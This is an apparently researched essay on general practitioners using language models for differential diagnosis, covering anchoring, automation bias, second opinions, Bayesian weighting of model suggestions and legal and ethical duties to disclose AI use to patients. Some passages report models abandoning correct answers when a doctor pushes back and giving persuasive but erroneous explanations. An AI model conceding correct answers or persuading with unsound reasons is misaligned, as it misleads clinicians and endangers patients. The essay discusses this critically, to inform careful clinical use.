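A doctor can guard against both kinds of anchoring by writing down a diagnosis first and then giving the model only the findings. Everett and colleagues didn't ask either group to do this, although some of the 43 seem to have done it by mistake, pasting in the case without their answers. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes some evidence against withholding the diagnosis, a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which clinicians' suggestions improved the models' rankings. But the study pooled those suggestions, so individual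 clinicians' errors could partly cancel out, whereas a GP has only one guess to offer.

Writing an answer first also lets the doctor see what the advice changed. Among the physicians who went first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12. A physician who starts with the model's list has no earlier answer to compare with, and so can't notice a change from a better answer to a worse one. Cusacovich and colleagues found a hint of such changes in simulated consultations where the assistant's list was on screen throughout. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the list and 38.8% if they couldn't, though this gap too could be chance.

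Physicians who went first took only slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the others. When Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew from about one minute to one and a half. How much time a model adds or saves overall is much less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found an average of 0.4 minutes added, with a range from four minutes saved to five added.

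Once doctors have written down a diagnosis, their confidence in it may be the best guide to whether to consult a model at all. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed most of them, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, and it hurt their performance when the model was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes showing AI advice only to doctors who are in doubt. Doctors using a chatbot can consider their own uncertainty, but they can't judge the chatbot's from its wording, which is about equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

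### Warning lights and training

A tool can warn the doctor when a particular piece of advice looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic light. The score was the average of ratings by three models from different families. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

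That is a useful gain for something a doctor can read in seconds, but it probably overstates what the lights would do in a clinic. ChatGPT had not made the planted errors itself, so other models may spot them easily. Models learn from much the same medical literature, so they are more likely to share the errors they make on their own. Three of them could then rate a wrong answer highly and turn the light green. The trial also tested both warnings together, so we can't tell whether the general accuracy figure helped. A GP can't add a traffic light to a tool, so the developer or the hospital has to build it and pay for the extra models.

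Doctors can arrange their own training in using language models, but the evidence that it helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 60 physicians who had all taken AI training. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% on written cases and those without it 42.6%, in about the same time per case (604 and 635 seconds). Goh and colleagues found a gain of only 2 points among physicians without such training. The training does not necessarily explain the larger gain in Pakistan, because both groups there had taken it, and physicians who score 42.6% unaided have far more to gain from a model than Goh's, who scored 74%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it.

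*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that physicians with 20 hours of training were still susceptible to planted errors. The main argument for training is that it takes little time, since 20 hours spread over 1,000 consultations is 72 seconds each.

### Opening the source and asking again

The easiest check is to compare the model's account of the patient with one's own notes. One of Everett's physicians noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever, and objected. The physician was right, because the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C) and a fever starts at 100.4°F (38°C). The model agreed immediately, but its agreement proves little because models also back down when the objection is wrong.

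Opening a cited article takes longer, perhaps two or three minutes, though none of these studies timed it. Physicians in Chanda's study gave up correct answers most often when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, so a glance at the title is not enough. The doctor needs to find the sentence on which the advice depends and ask whether it applies to this patient. If the model cites an article on air travel to support its suggestion of a clot, the article may well report that long flights raise the risk without covering whether the risk is still raised five weeks later, which the GP needs to know. A GP can't check every reference this way, and should do it only for claims that would change what they do next.

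The doctor could also ask another model. Bokov and colleagues tested panels of AI "specialists" on 300 published cases. Each specialist wrote an opinion, and the panel combined them through rounds of review. The combined reports scored higher than the lead specialist's opinion alone, including on factual grounding, though the scores came from another AI model, which the researchers had calibrated against physicians' ratings. In one large comparison they review, systems of several agents were only moderately more accurate than a single model, although they used over ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. Most of the benefit may come from asking repeatedly, since much of it remains when one model answers several times and the user takes the most common answer. Discussion between models can also make answers worse, because pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view.

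For a GP, asking a second model usually means leaving the approved tool and losing confidentiality. Asking the approved tool again in a new session takes under a minute and stays within the contract. The GP can then see which suggestions come and go by chance, but can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

### Whether a model can be a peer

Checking resolves some disagreements by showing that one side made an error. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) use three breast cancer cases to separate these disagreements from the rest. In one case, the doctor has copied down the wrong treatment history and the system is right, which they call a mistake. In another, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints, which is a malfunction. In both cases, the doctor should side with whichever party made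 no error. In the remaining case, the system finds an early cancer and the doctor finds none, but the doctor can see how the evidence might support either view. Only this last conflict is a candidate for what they call a meaningful disagreement.

The GP's conflict with the model over the clot is of this last kind if the GP entered the findings correctly and the model repeated them correctly. The weight the model's view then deserves depends partly on what kind of adviser it is. Some clinicians interviewed in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* treated an AI tool for skin cancer as a more expert colleague, while others treated it as a peer or as less expert than themselves.

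Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a diagnostic AI system isn't a doctor's peer. When one doctor asks another for a second opinion, both must take as much care as if they were making the first diagnosis. They have similar training and the same evidence, so on what philosophers call the equal-weight view, each should become less confident on learning that the other disagrees. They can then settle the disagreement by exchanging reasons. A doctor can't do this with a diagnostic AI system, and so must either accept a recommendation they can't confirm or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it. The doctor is responsible for the result either way.

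They were writing before chatbots, which will discuss their reasons for as long as the doctor likes. Those reasons are a poor substitute for a colleague's, because they may not be what produced the answer, and the model may abandon a correct answer when the doctor pushes back. Reasons can also persuade without being sound. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which model-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

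*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a model can't be an equal partner in a clinical judgement because it can't understand moral norms or accept responsibility. This is true, but it doesn't settle how much to believe the model. A D-dimer result has no moral standing either, and doctors rightly change their minds because of it. The GP most needs to know how often the model is right when they disagree.

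### Calling in a colleague

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If the system confirms the doctor's diagnosis, the doctor goes ahead. If it departs too far from the diagnosis, the doctor gets a second opinion from a human colleague. The system handles routine confirmation, and conflicts go to a person who can give reasons and respond to them. The rule has a precedent in German breast screening, where a second doctor routinely checks the first one's reading.

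The rule is impractical if every disagreement triggers it. In the worked example of a doctor who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 85% of the time, exactly one of them is right for 360 of 1,000 patients. That is more than a third of patients, too many for any practice to refer to a colleague. The gain might also be small. Suppose the colleague picks the right one of the two diagnoses 70% of the time. The doctor would then be right for 847 patients, compared with 827 without the colleague, so it takes 18 second opinions to correct one diagnosis. A specialist who picks correctly 90% of the time would bring the total to 919, which is one more correct diagnosis for every four opinions.

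The same example shows why some people would skip the colleague. Among the 360 patients, the model is right for 255, or 71%. If the colleague is right less often than that, patients would be better off if the doctor always sided with the model. This objection is serious for hard or rare diseases, where models do well. It is much weaker in general practice, because nobody knows whether the 71% applies there. Choosing between two named diagnoses is also easier than making one from scratch, so a good colleague may well be right more often than the model.

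Delay can also be a strong objection. A specialist's written advice may take days, and a clot in the lung can kill sooner. Berz, writing about the same problem from a legal perspective, favours automatic escalation to a human reviewer in high-stakes settings such as emergency care, particularly when the system's reported confidence is low. That works in a hospital with a senior doctor on duty, but a GP with an urgent worry would do better to test or refer the patient than to wait for an opinion.

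Another limitation is that the rule applies only when the doctor and the model disagree. In the example, both are wrong for 45 patients, and if they reach the same wrong diagnosis, nobody rechecks it. Agreement is especially weak evidence that a diagnosis is right when the doctor included a guess in the query.

Kempt and Nagel limit their rule to cases where the system departs "too far" from the doctor. The most workable test of that is whether the two diagnoses lead to different actions. If the model lists bronchitis and the GP diagnoses a viral cough, and neither needs treatment, there is nothing for a colleague to settle. When the actions do differ, the doctor should describe the patient to the colleague before mentioning the model's answer. Otherwise the colleague may anchor on that answer too, and the second opinion would not be independent of the model.

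Looking for a particular finding can sometimes settle the question faster than asking a colleague. The lung cancer system that Wang and colleagues tested lists, for each treatment option, the facts that must hold for it to go ahead and what to do if they don't. A GP can similarly ask a chatbot which finding would best distinguish asthma from a clot, then look for it.

Berz also considers letting the patient decide, but points out that patients can't fairly arbitrate between two authorities when they can't assess either. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* criticizes deferring to the system, overruling it and always seeking a human second opinion, and argues that the right response depends on the type of disagreement and the system's role. It adds that disagreement can be valuable in itself. Kempt and colleagues agree, quoting the philosopher John Dewey's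 remark that "conflict is the gadfly of thought". But they worry that if doctors must justify themselves every time they disagree with a machine, they may stop proposing unusual diagnoses, including rare diseases that already take a long time to diagnose.

### Advice that nobody can explain

A doctor who accepts a language model's advice may be unable to explain how the model produced it. Even the model's designers can't trace how its billions of parameters led to the answer "pulmonary embolism" for a particular patient. *Artificial intelligence for good health*, a review of the ethics literature, found frequent concern about this "black box" problem in diagnostic AI, along with calls for explainable systems.

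The ethicist Alex John London argues against that demand in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointing out that doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it works. Medicine's explanations have also often turned out to be wrong, so a convincing one is no substitute for measured results. London would judge a system by whether people have tested it and found it accurate for the task at hand. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma develop the idea in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), arguing that a doctor can be justified in believing the output of a reliable process even if nobody can see inside it. The evidence of reliability includes checks that the software does what its designers intended, tests of how it handles altered inputs, its record in use, and expert judgement. They add that a doctor can't decide what to do from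 a reliable result alone, because the decision also depends on the patient's interests and wishes.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens raise the opposing worry in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020). A doctor who disagrees with an opaque system can't examine its reasoning, and so can't tell which of them is wrong. Deferring may then be the safest choice professionally, because following an accurate system is easier to defend than overruling it. Over time the doctor remains responsible for decisions but loses the authority to make them. Kempt and colleagues describe the same pressure as a "shadow expertise" that competes with the doctor's but carries no responsibility.

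London's argument is stronger on the question of what to believe. If large trials showed that a tool found clots in patients like this one and rarely raised false alarms, it would be strange to ignore it because nobody could explain why it worked. But Grote and Berens describe a real problem with acting on the tool's advice. Trials measure average results, and the doctor has to decide about one patient, who may differ from the average in a way that the doctor can see but that isn't in the model's input. A doctor who knows that the patient's ankle is swollen from yesterday's football match has reason to discount advice based on the swelling, but only if the doctor knows that the advice is based on it.

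The dispute matters less for chatbots than it seems to, because nobody has measured in general practice the reliability that London, and Durán and Jongsma, require. Their position supports relying on an unexplained tool only if it has passed the right tests.

Berz's legal analysis reaches a similar conclusion. A doctor who follows unexplained advice is taking reasonable care if an examination, scan or blood test independently confirms it. If the stakes are grave and the doctor can see no rationale for the advice, they may have a duty to investigate further before relying on it. Berz gives the example of a doctor who orders no more tests after a tool fails to flag a brain tumour. Relying on a tool that an official body has endorsed is reasonable at first sight, but that protection weakens if the case is outside the tool's intended use or the patient's other findings conflict with its advice.

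### What a second place on the list does to a 1% chance

Bayes' rule gives exactly how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. To apply it, the GP needs three numbers: the probability of a clot before asking the model, how often the model names a clot in patients who have one, and how often it names one in patients who don't.

Suppose the model names a clot in 80% of patients who have one and 10% of those who don't. Of 1,000 patients like the invented one, ten have a clot, and the model names it in eight. It also names a clot in 99 of the other 990. When the model names a clot, the chance that the patient has one is therefore 8 ÷ (8 + 99), or about 7%. If it names a clot in 50% of patients without one, the chance is 8 ÷ (8 + 495), or about 1.6%.

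People tend to misjudge by a wide margin how likely a disease is after a positive test. Berz gives the standard example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. If a woman whose risk before the test was 1% gets a positive result, a doctor may tell her that she very probably has cancer, but the true chance is about 9%.

The GP can compare the result with a published threshold. In 2004 the American emergency physician Jeffrey Kline and colleagues calculated that testing for a clot in the lung does more good than harm only when its probability is above about 1.8%. Below that, the harm from needless scans and blood thinners outweighs the benefit of finding clots. They proposed eight criteria for recognising patients below this threshold: age under 50, pulse under 100, oxygen saturation of at least 95%, no coughed-up blood, no oestrogen treatment,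 no earlier clot, no swelling of one leg, and no recent surgery or serious injury. The invented patient meets all eight.

| How often the model names a clot in patients without one | Chance of a clot if the model names it | Chance if it doesn't | Above the 1.8% threshold when named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 0.2% | Yes |
| 30% | 2.6% | 0.3% | Yes |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.4% | No |
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.0% | No |

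The crossing point is at 44%. If a model names a clot in more than 44% of breathless patients who don't have one, its advice gives the GP no reason to test, even though the model catches eight clots in ten. The model in the bottom row names a clot equally often whether or not there is one, so its advice contains no information.

The false-alarm rate also determines how many people have scans. If the GP orders a D-dimer test only for patients in whom the model names a clot, then at a false-alarm rate of 10% about 57 of the 1,000 have a scan, and one scan in seven or eight finds a clot. At a rate of 50%, about 255 have a scan, and one in 34 finds a clot.

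A second model's agreement is hard to weigh for the same reason. If the second model had the same rates of 80% and 10%, and its errors were independent of the first model's, its agreement would raise the chance from 7% to 39%. If it always gave the same answer as the first, the chance would stay at 7%. The true figure is unknown but lies between the two.

A less obvious mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The GP's 1% estimate already accounts for the patient's flight. If the model names a clot only because of the flight, its answer adds no new information, and the estimate should hardly change. The rates in the calculation have to come from patients with the same story rather than breathless patients in general.

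### Acting without the rates

None of the trials described so far has measured how often a model names a clot in general practice patients who have one and in those who don't. A GP therefore can't do the calculation properly for this patient, or for almost any other. *Beyond Automation* asks whether a probability from a system can reasonably count as knowledge for this decision and this patient. A diagnosis's position on a chatbot's list isn't a probability, so the GP should treat it with even more caution.

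A practice could estimate the more important of the two missing rates itself. Patients with a clot are rare, but any practice has plenty of breathless patients who turned out not to have one. If the practice's rules on using records for audit allow it, someone could run fifty of these patients' past records through the approved tool and count how often it puts a clot in its top two diagnoses. Fifty records are enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 50%, and the work would take an afternoon.

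Until somebody does this, the sensible policy is for doctors to add things on the model's advice more readily than they remove them. A bad suggestion that leads the GP to add a question, an examination or a cheap test usually takes a few minutes or a little blood from the patient, but the patient could die if the GP drops a clot from the list because the model wrongly left it out. So a suggestion from the model is reason enough to look again, but the absence of a diagnosis from its answer should never be the only reason to stop looking. To remove a serious diagnosis, a doctor needs a finding that counts against it.

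This policy needs a limit, because cheap tests can lead to expensive follow-up. If a doctor orders one test for each of five diagnoses, and each test gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people, about 23% of healthy patients will have at least one abnormal result to follow up. A blood count rarely leads to anything worse than a repeat test, but the cost of a D-dimer test includes the scans that follow its many false alarms.

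Suppose the GP takes a minute to run the same query again without the flight, and the model still lists a clot second. One repeat is weak evidence because the lists vary, but it suggests that the model ranks a clot high for most people with unexplained breathlessness, and that the flight it gave as its reason had little effect on the ranking. The GP checks the patient's legs again, asks about chest pain on breathing in, and finds nothing. The estimate stays near 1%, below the threshold, and the patient meets all eight of Kline's criteria.

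The GP orders a blood count and a breathing test, does not order a D-dimer, and keeps the clot on the list of possible diagnoses in case she gets worse. The model seemed to recommend something different, so the GP will need to write down the reasons.

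## Telling the patient

The GP in the invented case has settled on a blood count and a breathing test, and must now explain the plan to the patient. She doesn't know that the GP consulted a language model, or that it put a clot in the lung second on its list of possible causes. Regulators, lawmakers and ethicists disagree about how much of this she should hear.

### Mentioning, explaining and asking permission

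Part of the disagreement comes from treating three acts as one: mentioning the model, explaining its part in the diagnosis and asking permission to use it. The GP can mention in seconds that a computer program helped with the list of possible causes. Explaining takes longer, because the patient needs to hear what the model suggested, what the GP made of that and how such tools go wrong. The GP has to ask permission before typing anything, because even a full explanation afterwards comes too late for the patient to refuse.

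Many doctors are unsure which of these they owe. Meghan Hurley, a researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, says in *Clinicians Need More Clarity on Ethical Obligations with AI* (Kusterbeck, 2025) that clinicians want "more concrete and realistic guidance". The White House declared in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) that people have a right to know about AI that affects them, in terms they can easily understand, but it did not specify what a doctor should do about this in a ten-minute appointment.

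### What counts as material

In the law of informed consent, a doctor's duty to disclose a fact depends on whether it is material, meaning that it matters to the patient's decision. The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was small, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because the chance of serious harm to the baby was very low and she believed that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest. The shoulders stuck, and the boy was left with cerebral palsy.

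The Supreme Court found for Montgomery. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Doctors can therefore no longer defend not disclosing a material risk by showing that other doctors wouldn't disclose it either, as *Bolam* had allowed.

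About half of American states use a similar test, which became well known through *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a case about a surgeon who had not warned a young man of a 1% risk of paralysis. In the other states, doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor would. Neither test clearly covers AI. The law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that American consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases. She made exceptions for cases where the patient asks directly or the AI's role is material to a decision about surgery or treatment.

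These tests suit treatments better than diagnostic queries. An operation carries known risks to the patient's body, and the patient can decline it. A query does nothing to the patient's body. The risk is that the GP will reason worse with it than alone, though the GP could also misdiagnose the patient without it. In *Montgomery* the judges distinguished identifying the possible investigations and treatments, which is a matter of professional skill, from discussing them with the patient. Querying a model is part of identifying them.

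The model becomes relevant to consent when the GP recommends something because of the model's answer. If the GP proposes a scan, the patient is entitled to hear about the radiation, the alternatives and why the GP suspects a clot. If the GP suspects a clot only because a model listed it, most people would want to know that before agreeing.

The patient's right to hear about alternatives is narrower. Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence* explains that in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the court held that doctors need not discuss treatments they judge unreasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. By the same reasoning, the GP probably has no duty to offer a D-dimer test just because a clot was second on the list.

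Berz identifies three situations in which patients are especially entitled to know about AI: when it largely replaces the doctor's judgement, when its opacity brings new risks, and when it makes up for a gap in the doctor's expertise. An example of the third is a GP who asks a model about a disease they have never seen. Berz also argues from *Montgomery* that if a tool is known to perform worse for a group the patient belongs to, the extra risk of misdiagnosis may be material and so need disclosing. If nobody has tested the tool on that group, Berz thinks the doctor may have no duty to say so, because the duty depends on a clinically significant risk rather than abstract uncertainty.

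That last distinction gives developers a poor incentive, since the doctor has nothing to disclose if the company never tests its tool on a minority. It also may not reflect what patients care about, since a woman whose doctor relies on a tool that nobody has tried on people like her might well consider that important.

### What professional guidance asks for

Four medical sources answer the question for individual doctors, and they ask for different amounts.

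| | Mention the model | Explain its part | Ask permission first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB (United States) | Yes, including when and how the doctor uses AI | Yes, including its capabilities, its limits and what happens to the data | Yes, before applying a tool to the patient's care |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | Yes, in a simple statement if the risk is low | Yes, explicitly, if high-risk AI influences clinical decisions | Yes, if AI plays a significant role in diagnosis, treatment or delivery of care |
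| American College of Physicians | Usually, since it advises erring towards disclosure | In detail that suits the patient | No blanket rule; the doctor uses judgement |
| BMJ (advice for England) | Not a duty, but better to do it | The doctor should be able to say why they chose this tool | No, but consider an alternative if the patient objects |

FSMB's rule is the broadest. It requires permission because what a patient says in the room may go into the tool. That reason doesn't apply to a general question with no patient details, but the disclosure rule covers "when and how AI is used in their care", which might include such a question. FSMB also expects doctors to be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently, and says a list of AI-generated risks and benefits is no substitute for a conversation.

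New Zealand's rule is more practical because the duty grows with the risk and the doctor can decide how much detail to give. It is also the only one of the four that comes from a regulator. But the guidance does not define high-risk AI or a significant role, so a doctor who asks a model for a differential diagnosis has to guess whether either term applies.

The College's paper, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, argues that doctors should lean towards telling patients when they use AI, because it is new and many patients worry about it. According to epocrates, disclosure need not cover every detail of every model. Doctors should be ready to explain what a system does and whether it applies to the patient, as they already do with trial findings. If doctors should tell patients because AI is new, that duty may shrink as AI becomes familiar, just as few doctors now mention that a machine has interpreted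 a heart trace.

In the BMJ's advice, published in September 2026, Бахарев reports that doctors in England have no duty to tell patients about AI. But according to the same advice, a doctor might already face criticism for failing to give patients material information about AI or about reasonable alternatives. The two statements are compatible because the *Montgomery* duty still applies even though there is no general duty to tell patients about AI. An English GP may therefore keep quiet about most queries, but not about one that a reasonable patient would think significant.

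### Laws that bind doctors

A few American states have gone further and require disclosure by law. According to an American Medical Association brief, Texas and Utah are among the states with laws on AI in clinical care, and several states limit its use, require disclosure or do both. These laws vary so much in scope that the same query could be covered in one state but not in another.

| Law | When it applies | What the patient must be told | Exceptions | The GP's query |
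|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188, since September 2025 | A health practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the patient's record | That the practitioner uses it | The disclosure clause has none | Covered |
| Texas HB 149, since January 2026 | AI plays a part in a health care service or treatment | That they are interacting with AI, no later than the day the service begins | In an emergency, the notice can follow as soon as reasonably possible | Unclear |
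| California AB 3030, since January 2025 | A clinic or practice uses generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical information | That AI generated the message, and how to reach a human | Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed; administrative messages | Not covered |
| Utah SB 226, since May 2025 | A patient interacts with generative AI as part of a licensed professional's services, in a high-risk exchange such as medical advice | That they are interacting with AI | Lower-risk exchanges, unless the person asks | Probably not covered |

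SB 1188 is the only one of these laws that plainly covers a doctor who privately asks a model what might be wrong with a patient. It permits diagnostic use if the doctor acts within their licence, no other law forbids it, and the doctor reviews all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards. The doctor must disclose the use to patients. The law doesn't require consent or specify when the doctor must disclose, in what words or in how much detail, so a GP in Texas could comply with one sentence at the end of the appointment.

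HB 149 sets an exact deadline, but it is less clear whether the law applies when a GP consults a language model. Most of its disclosure section is about government agencies whose AI systems deal directly with the public. The notice it prescribes tells people that they are interacting with AI, which a patient whose GP types a query is not doing. A cautious Texas practice will give one notice that satisfies both laws.

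California's law covers messages to patients. If the GP copied the model's account of breathlessness into a letter, the letter would need a notice only if the GP sent it unread. UC San Diego Health adds a notice even to replies that its doctors have reviewed after AI helped draft them. *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the wording as "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the doctor's name. The health system's AI committee debated whether the notice was necessary, since doctors use other shortcuts without announcing them, and decided that it was.

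According to McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals*, the first version of Utah's law, from 2024, treated doctors more strictly than ordinary businesses. Those businesses had to disclose AI only to customers who asked. A 2025 amendment limited doctors' duty to disclose to high-risk exchanges, but it is still hard to tell when the duty applies. Knobbe Martens' *Utah SB 226 Compliance Chart* (2025) considers a doctor who prescribes a wearable device with AI in it, and concludes only that disclosure "may be required", depending on whether the patient's use of it at home counts as the doctor's service. A Utah draft bill dated 24 November 2026 would require doctors to tell patients when they use certain AI systems, and would settle who is liable when AI errors cause harm, according to Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*.

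### The case for telling patients

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, sorts the arguments for a general duty to disclose into four kinds, based on risk, rights, materiality and autonomy, and rejects all of them. Some of these arguments are weaker than others.

One argument for telling patients is that they should know about anything that could harm them, and AI makes mistakes. But tired doctors also make mistakes, and nobody expects a GP to tell patients about a bad night's sleep. The argument works better for particular tools and patients, such as Berz's known weakness with a subgroup of patients.

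In the earlier worked example, 37 patients in 1,000 (3.7%) missed a correct diagnosis because of a model's wrong advice, but 164 got a correct diagnosis that they would have missed without the model. A GP who mentioned only the 37 would mislead patients. A 3.7% risk may seem large enough to mention, since in *Chester v Afshar* (2004) an English surgeon was at fault for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. But many wrong diagnoses do far less harm than that.

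Information is material if it would affect the patient's decision. Surveys suggest that many patients would think differently about care guided by AI, but it is hard to identify which decision is at stake. A patient has little reason to care whether AI suggested a blood test, but may have good reason to if it suggested having a scan or going without one.

If patients have a right to refuse the use of AI in their diagnosis, as the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020, doctors must tell them when AI is used, because patients can't refuse what they don't know about. But patients who can refuse a blood test still have no general right to control how a doctor thinks, for example by forbidding the doctor to read a textbook about the result. A right to refuse the model is easier to defend when the query contains the patient's own details, because the patient has a confidentiality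 interest in where those details go.

Autonomy is the best reason to tell patients in ordinary practice, partly because it is the most useful. A patient who knows about the query can object to it, ask what the model suggested, or correct what the GP typed. She is also the most likely to notice an error in the description. If the GP in the invented case had read out "known asthmatic" from the record, she might have replied that nobody had ever tested her for asthma. Reading the description aloud would take half a minute. The benefit of doing so is plausible, but the trials of doctors using models have not measured it.

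Another common argument for telling patients is that it protects trust. The Federation of State Medical Boards warns that doctors who conceal AI's role, or can't explain it, may undermine trust. This could be true when patients find out later, but it is harder to reconcile with experiments in which people trusted doctors less after learning that they used AI.

### The case against a general duty

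Doctors don't tell patients about most of the things that inform their decisions. In JAMA in 2025, Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu give the examples of automatic heart-trace readers, rule-based risk scores and summaries from UpToDate, a reference website for doctors. They ask whether AI tools should be treated similarly, as quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025).

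Comparing a model to a textbook works well when the GP is looking up a fact. The comparison is weaker when the model proposes a diagnosis from the patient's history, because a textbook is the same for every reader and receives no information about her. Using a model this way is more like ringing a specialist, and doctors often tell patients when they do that. Patients also expect doctors to use books and ask colleagues, but they don't yet know what to expect of AI.

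Hatherley's most distinctive objection is that mandatory disclosure could harm patients by letting others escape accountability. A hospital that has told patients it uses AI may treat harm caused by a bad tool as a risk they accepted. This shouldn't work in law, because patients who agree to the use of a model haven't agreed to careless use, and British law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But few patients know that, so disclosure could still discourage complaints. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* makes a related point about the forms that American patients sign on arrival. It calls such consent "both coerced and often unwitting", because patients who don't accept the terms can't get care at that clinic, and they rarely read or understand the long forms.

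The objection that disclosure shifts blame to the patient is a good one against forms but doesn't hold up well against conversation. A GP who says "I've checked this and I'm responsible for the decision" has not shifted any blame. It would be sensible for disclosure rules to require doctors to state their responsibility for the decision.

Telling patients also takes time. A GP who sees 30 patients a day and consults a model about ten of them would spend two and a half minutes a day mentioning it, at 15 seconds each. A three-minute consent discussion with each of the ten would take half an hour, or three appointments that other patients would lose. Patients can also take in only so many warnings. These burdens are a strong reason not to require formal consent for every query, but they hardly count against mentioning the model in a sentence.

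### Deciding by risk and by what the patient can do

Mello, Char and Xu take a middle position. They ask how likely a tool is to cause physical harm after human checking has caught some of its errors, and whether patients can do anything with the information. If the risk of harm is high and patients can act on the information, the organisation should ask for their consent. If only one of these is true, it should notify them. If neither is true, it doesn't have to do either.

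The second question helps explain why only some uses of AI call for telling the patient. A patient can't usefully respond to news that software orders the hospital's bandages. But someone who knows that AI drafted an email may question an odd sentence in it, and a daughter who knows that AI wrote her mother's nursing summary may check it for mistakes. In the invented case, the patient should be told because she can ask the GP not to use the model. Whether the GP should also ask for her consent depends on the risk that remains after the GP has checked the model's answer.

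That is where the framework is weakest. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* points out that the framework relies on people to catch errors while conceding that automation bias may stop them. The physicians in Chanda's study gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model contradicted them, so an organisation can't assume that the remaining risk is low. The critique adds that organisations will tend to choose the category that requires nothing of them, and that many can't judge the risk. In a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks.

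Another of its criticisms is less convincing. It finds a tension between the claim that patients suffer from information overload and the expectation that they will check AI's work. But a patient who would ignore forty notices during a hospital stay may still make good use of one from her GP about her own diagnosis. The framework's main gap for a GP is that it tells organisations how to sort tools, but a single tool can have many uses. A GP can use the same model to look up a dose and, five minutes later, change a diagnosis because of its answer.

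The bioethicists Susannah Rose and Devora Shapiro use the same three outcomes but give more weight to how independently the tool acts. They also consider the burden of asking for consent. Rose told Kusterbeck that long consent discussions can interfere with good care and can confuse and worry patients. By this test, a model that only suggests diagnoses to a GP requires less disclosure than one that decides who gets a scan.

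### What patients want

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% of whom said it was extremely or very important to be told about AI in their care. If AI helps to make a diagnosis, 81% want to be told, compared with 56% if it schedules an appointment. Most (63%) would like more say over whether their doctors use AI, while 21% are content with the say they have. Nearly half didn't know whether a doctor had ever used AI in their care.

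White adults were more likely to want to know about AI in a diagnosis (86%) than Hispanic (72%) or Black adults (64%). Healio's *Most patients want to be notified about use of AI* (2024) describes an earlier survey that found a similar difference between white and Black patients, and more interest among women than men. The College's advice to tailor disclosure could go wrong if doctors relied on guesses about a patient's group. A majority of every group wanted to know, so it is safer to mention the model and let the patient ask for more or less detail.

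People who want to know whether AI is used in their care are often uneasy about it. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report from the same survey that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment in their own care, while 30% were comfortable. Overall, 37% expected AI to lead to better health for patients and 36% expected worse. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected better health, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults. Pasquini notes in the online version that 47% expected AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors and 10% expected it to improve them.

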